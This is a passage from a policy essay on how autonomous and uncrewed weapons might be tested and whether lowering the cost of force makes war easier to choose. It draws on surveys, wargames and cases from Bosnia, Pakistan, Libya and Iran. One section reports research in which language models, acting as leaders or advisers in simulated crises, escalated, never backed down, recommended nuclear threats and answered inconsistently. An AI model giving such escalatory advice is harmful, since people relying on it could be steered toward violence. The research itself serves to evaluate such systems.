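| Political tests | What an operation is for, and what it will cost if the system fails | Planners and wargames that use measured error rates |
| Case-by-case review | Whether a weapon's error rate is below a stated figure | The figure itself, independent testers, ranges with jamming, and money for retests |
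| Fast deployment | Whether a system works well enough to start, and whether it is getting worse | Automated tests for each version, field monitoring, and an officer who can withdraw it |
| Prohibition | Whether a weapon falls under the ban, and whether states comply | Engineers to examine captured weapons, and secure records of attacks |
| Capability thresholds | Whether a model can do something dangerous | Skilled attackers, secure test networks and early access to models |
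| State superintelligence programme | Whether the next step could cause a disaster | Researchers who can explain the model's behaviour, independent risk assessors, and time |

The political tests take the fewest resources to apply, because a cabinet can write down its objective without a test range. But it can't judge whether its forces are sufficient without an estimate of how many drones will miss, so even this approach depends on some of the forecasts that Kuntz wants.

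Case-by-case review would be the most expensive for conventional weapons if officials took their own standards seriously. Directive 3000.09 sets no error rate, so reviewers can accept 30 trials or demand 3,000. A ministry could control the cost by matching the number of trials to the possible harm. Thirty trials might be enough for a jammer that can't injure anyone, while a swarm that hunts scattered tanks would need thousands, many of them conducted under jamming.

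Faster deployment requires more testing capacity because new versions arrive sooner. Current American policy has shortened the deadlines while cutting the independent office. Fast deployment would be easier to defend if every fielded system sent back records of its errors and an officer outside the programme could suspend it without permission from whoever had promised to deliver it.

A ban on weapons that target people would require less testing, but its supporters would need to pay for investigators. Their ban on unpredictable weapons would require the same trials as a weapons review.

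Under capability thresholds, a government needs far more effort to clear a model than to restrict one. One success can establish that a model is able to do something, as it did on the British cyber range. But a model that fails ten attempts out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26 percent, and a more skilled tester might raise it further. The government also needs assessors who can match the best attackers, and technology companies can usually pay people with those skills more.

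Repeated trials can't provide the assurance that a superintelligence programme would need. To show by trials alone that a step met Arthur Compton's limit of a three-in-a-million chance of disaster, a government would have to take that step a million times without a disaster, and it could not survive a failure.

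## Whether cheaper force makes war easier to choose

A government could know a drone's error rate exactly and still use the drone too readily. The Weinberger tests relied partly on leaders' fear of losing soldiers, and if machines are lost instead, a written threshold may have to replace some of the caution that fear produced. Supporters of fast deployment can answer that saving soldiers' lives is a large part of the reason to deploy these systems, and that a government has less reason to retaliate when it has lost only a machine.

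Casualties affect both whether a government uses force and how it responds to an attack. Drones could therefore make small clashes more common but each one less likely to grow into a war.

### Casualties and the price of fighting

*Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs*, from the American foreign policy think tank FPRI, argues that presidents would choose force more often if it put fewer troops in danger. Sending troops into danger hurts presidents politically, and robots that need no crews nearby would remove most of that harm. The War Powers Resolution might not restrain presidents, partly because it doesn't mention the CIA, which has flown armed drones. Enemies who could no longer reach soldiers might instead attack civilians, including tourists, students and embassy staff.

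Political scientists make a similar argument in terms of bargaining, and Walsh and Schulzke (2018) apply it to drones in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 20 from fighting. A expects to gain 40 from war (60 minus 20), so it should accept any deal that gives it at least 40. B expects to gain 20 (40 minus 20), so it should concede up to 80. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 80 to fighting.

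If drones cut A's costs to 5, A will hold out for at least 55. A deal is still possible, so cheaper force does not cause war by itself, but it leaves less room for mistakes. If A wrongly believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 70 at the old costs, which B would still concede. At the new costs it will demand at least 85, which B would refuse. Drones might also raise B's losses, in which case B would concede more and the range of possible deals might not shrink, though any settlement would favour A.

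Some critics describe the problem as moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks because someone else will bear the loss. Walsh and Schulzke attribute this argument to Sarah Kreps and John Kaag, who argue that drones shift the dangers of war onto foreign civilians and so make a country more willing to enter fights it would otherwise avoid. The argument is plausible, but for years its supporters had little evidence about drones themselves and relied on analogies and older research on casualties.

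### What Americans say they would support

Walsh and Schulzke tested this question with survey experiments. In one, respondents read a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen. The researchers randomly varied whether the planned American attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and respondents rated their support for the attack on a seven-point scale. Walsh and Schulzke surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and a second group of 1,202 people recruited online.

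Support for attacks by drones and by crewed aircraft was about the same. In the representative sample, the odds that someone would give the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones, after adjusting for party, age and other characteristics. This effect is modest. If half the public fully supported a drone attack, about 42 percent would fully support the same attack by paratroopers. Without the adjustments, the gap was smaller and only weakly significant. In the online group, the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower for paratroopers.

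In another experiment, 1,000 adults each chose five times between two proposed attacks that differed at random in six respects. They again preferred drones to ground troops, but did not significantly prefer them to crewed aircraft. They also cared whether an attack would succeed and whether it would kill civilians.

The most relevant experiment for the last-resort test concerned a bridge in Iraq that militants were about to attack. Half of the 1,147 respondents in the analysis read that alternatives to American intervention were likely to work, and the other half read that they weren't. Good alternatives cut the odds of stronger support by about 49 percent for drones, 37 percent for crewed aircraft and 55 percent for ground troops. The difference between drones and troops is well within the margin of error. People therefore still cared about alternatives when intervening put no Americans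 at risk, which they shouldn't have if drones create moral hazard. However, the alternatives were to drop weapons to Iraqi troops or fly in more Iraqi troops, so the experiment tested whether people wanted to avoid using American force, not whether they preferred diplomacy to violence.

Even the modest preference for drones over troops may be partly an artefact. Respondents who read that a president has chosen drones may infer, for instance, that the mission would be unusually dangerous on the ground. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated the research in three new experiments, but told respondents that the weather had determined the means of attack. Support then no longer differed between drones and ground troops. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a failed replication.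 But McDonald and Walsh deliberately changed the design, so their result mainly suggests a different explanation for the earlier one.

These surveys are fairly good evidence that drones don't greatly change American opinion about striking terrorists, but weaker evidence about other wars. Walsh and Schulzke think that respondents treated drones and crewed aircraft alike because America's recent enemies could rarely shoot down a plane. China could shoot down many, so the choice between risking pilots and risking machines would matter much more. The surveys also measure what the public would accept, while the concern is what leaders would order.

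### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied what happens after force has been used. He proposed that losing a drone gives officers less reason to weaken the attacker's forces, and makes them less angry, than losing a crewed aircraft. A government can also hide or disown a lost drone more easily than a dead or captured pilot.

He tested this by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after Katunia, a fictional country, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

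All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend one anyway, the probability of this exact split would have been 1 in 35. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. One drone team would have recovered or destroyed the wreckage, but only "if easy". The drone teams joked about the loss but still wanted to deter further attacks, and they proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force.

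In the wargames, four people died when the crewed aircraft was lost, so the effect of the deaths was mixed with the effect of the aircraft being crewed. A survey of 158 American officers helped to separate the two. Some read that the pilot had been killed, others that he had been captured or rescued. On average, officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

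All the players responded to a script, so no opponent could hit back. Elected leaders might also respond differently from officers because they answer to the public. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as Americans do. Restraint also has a drawback, since Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation.

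Lin-Greenberg also accepts the moral hazard argument. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about his book, reports that he expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Whether this means more wars depends on how much the number of clashes rises and how much the chance of each becoming a war falls. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved that chance, there would be 50 percent more wars. If they doubled the number of clashes and cut the chance by two-thirds, there would be a third fewer. Neither the surveys nor the wargames can provide these figures, so any claim that drones make war more or less likely overall is a guess.

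### Removing the operator as well

All of these experiments varied whether anyone was aboard the aircraft, not whether a person chose its targets. A pilot who flies a Predator from another continent is already safe, so making the Predator autonomous would save few more lives on the attacking side. If the problem is that governments choose war more readily when fewer of their own troops would die, a threshold that covers only autonomous weapons would miss much of that problem.

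Autonomy could still make force easier to use in other ways. One person could supervise many more drones, and an army would need fewer trained operators. Leaders would also find it easier to blame an attack on a malfunction, and an opponent might be unsure whether anyone had ordered it.

Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), come closer to testing autonomy. In these experiments, nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed more credible because people had less control over them. If that is right, a government may gain bargaining power by giving up the ability to change its mind, but it must then face the consequences if its threat fails. The experiments measured how people perceive threats, so they don't show that leaders with autonomous weapons start more wars.

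Conventional autonomous weapons may affect threats differently. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue that these weapons make threats more credible because a state can carry them out cheaply, without a large mobilisation, but that they also create new ways for conflicts to escalate unintentionally. Some of Lin-Greenberg's players thought almost the opposite about credibility. Given a choice between a crewed bomber and a similar uncrewed one, they sometimes sent the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked for both. The two views are compatible, because an opponent may believe that a state will send drones yet doubt that it will keep fighting if the drones fail.

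### Language models in a simulated crisis

Software could also make force easier to choose by recommending it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on how language models behave in simulated conflicts. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly useful as history.

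Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, Payne occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the model whose action had been changed.

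No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which may have discouraged compromise. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's win rate from zero to three-quarters and lowered Claude's from 100% to one-third. A ministry that tested a model only in scenarios without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave under time pressure.

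Jensen and his colleagues ran a much larger test, with less interaction. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Two of the five available answers were nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked one 40 percent of the time. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would suggest nuclear weapons if the options didn't include them.

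The inconsistency is more worrying than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, about the rate expected from a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt. An officer who asked once might mistake the answer for a settled judgement, when asking again could have produced a different one. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect real differences in strategy, but it could mislead a user who treats the model as a neutral adviser.

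These simulations don't show what governments would do. A model has no soldiers to lose and no election to face, and neither study varied whether people or machines would bear the losses. The simulations therefore can't test whether governments choose war more readily when fewer of their soldiers would die. They can show how a particular model behaves as an adviser under particular instructions, which is useful to a ministry deciding whether to field it. Before approving a model for crisis planning, officials could require repeated runs with the options in different orders, under deadlines, and with an explicit option to back down. Planners should then see the results of every run. These tests will matter more if AI systems begin to initiate actions while people monitor them, as the Pentagon expects in its revised targeting doctrine.

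Wargames with human players have a related limit, since they can show that a decision is plausible but can't predict it. Lin-Greenberg also warns that people may take more risks in a game because nobody will die. Human players still have an advantage over models because they bring real training, loyalties and anger.

### Bosnia, Pakistan and Iran

Some pairs of events suggest that losing a drone provokes less reaction than losing a crewed aircraft. In 1995 the American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down over Bosnia and evaded capture for six days, which became a major news story. A Predator drone lost over Bosnia that August attracted much less attention. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

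In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), this did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said at the time, "We had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

These cases fit Lin-Greenberg's theory, but they also differed in other ways. The jet was Russia's second loss in two months, so Russia might have responded more strongly even if both aircraft had been drones. Losing a crew also doesn't always lead to a strike. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States assembled a large force but did not attack. The danger to pilots did not prevent the American war with Iran in 2026, which involved crewed aircraft.

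It is even harder to tell whether drones have led governments to start using force. American drone strikes in Pakistan rose from four in 2007 to 119 in 2010, according to figures that Walsh and Schulzke report. The rise is consistent with moral hazard, because the United States was not officially at war there and no American pilots were at risk, but officials had also loosened the rules in early 2008 so that operators could attack groups who behaved like militants without identifying a particular leader. Strikes then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Stricter rules introduced in early 2012 may explain some of that year's fall, but not the fall in 2011.

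To isolate the effect of drones, a researcher would need to know what the United States would have done in Pakistan without them. It might have sent commandos or crewed aircraft, pressed Pakistan's army to act, or done nothing. Leaders choose drones partly because sending troops would be dangerous or politically awkward, so comparing drone and ground campaigns mostly compares different kinds of conflict.

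Libya shows more clearly that low risk can weaken a legal check. American drones carried out 145 strikes there between April and October 2011. In June the Obama administration told Congress that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, partly because American forces faced little danger. Crewed aircraft had also taken part, so the argument depended on the weakness of Libya's defences as well as on drones. A government with a stronger air force could make the same argument about almost any weak opponent.

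### Public support and last resort as criteria

The evidence suggests that needing public support does little to stop governments from starting to use force, with or without drones. Many Americans backed the hypothetical attack on Yemen even when it meant sending paratroopers. Casualties may restrain governments more effectively later on. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq all began with considerable support and became unpopular as they continued. Surveys about a proposed attack can't measure this later restraint, which is the one uncrewed weapons are most likely to remove. A drone campaign could go on for years without any of the country's own troops dying, so voters would have less reason to ask whether it is working.

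A government can replace that check with a deadline. Permission to use force could expire after, say, six months unless the legislature votes to renew it, whether or not any soldiers are in danger. Before each vote, officials would have to report how many strikes they had carried out, how many civilians had died, and whether the campaign was achieving its objective. The survey experiments suggest that people care about civilian deaths and success when they are told about them. A party with a comfortable majority could still renew permission for a pointless campaign, but only through a recorded vote.

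The last-resort criterion holds up better. In the bridge experiment, people wanted to avoid American force, even by drone, when alternatives were likely to work. But they knew about the alternatives only because the story mentioned them. The written case that legislators see before a strike should therefore list the alternatives and explain why each would probably fail.

A government should also apply the test before sending an uncrewed aircraft where an opponent is likely to shoot at it. Officials may regard such a flight as harmless because no pilot can die, but it could start a crisis. They should decide beforehand which responses the loss of the aircraft would justify. A sensible default would allow protests, sanctions or escorts for later flights, but require political leaders to make a new decision before any strike. The government shouldn't publish the exact limit, because a rival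 that knew it could destroy drones without being attacked would have little reason to stop.
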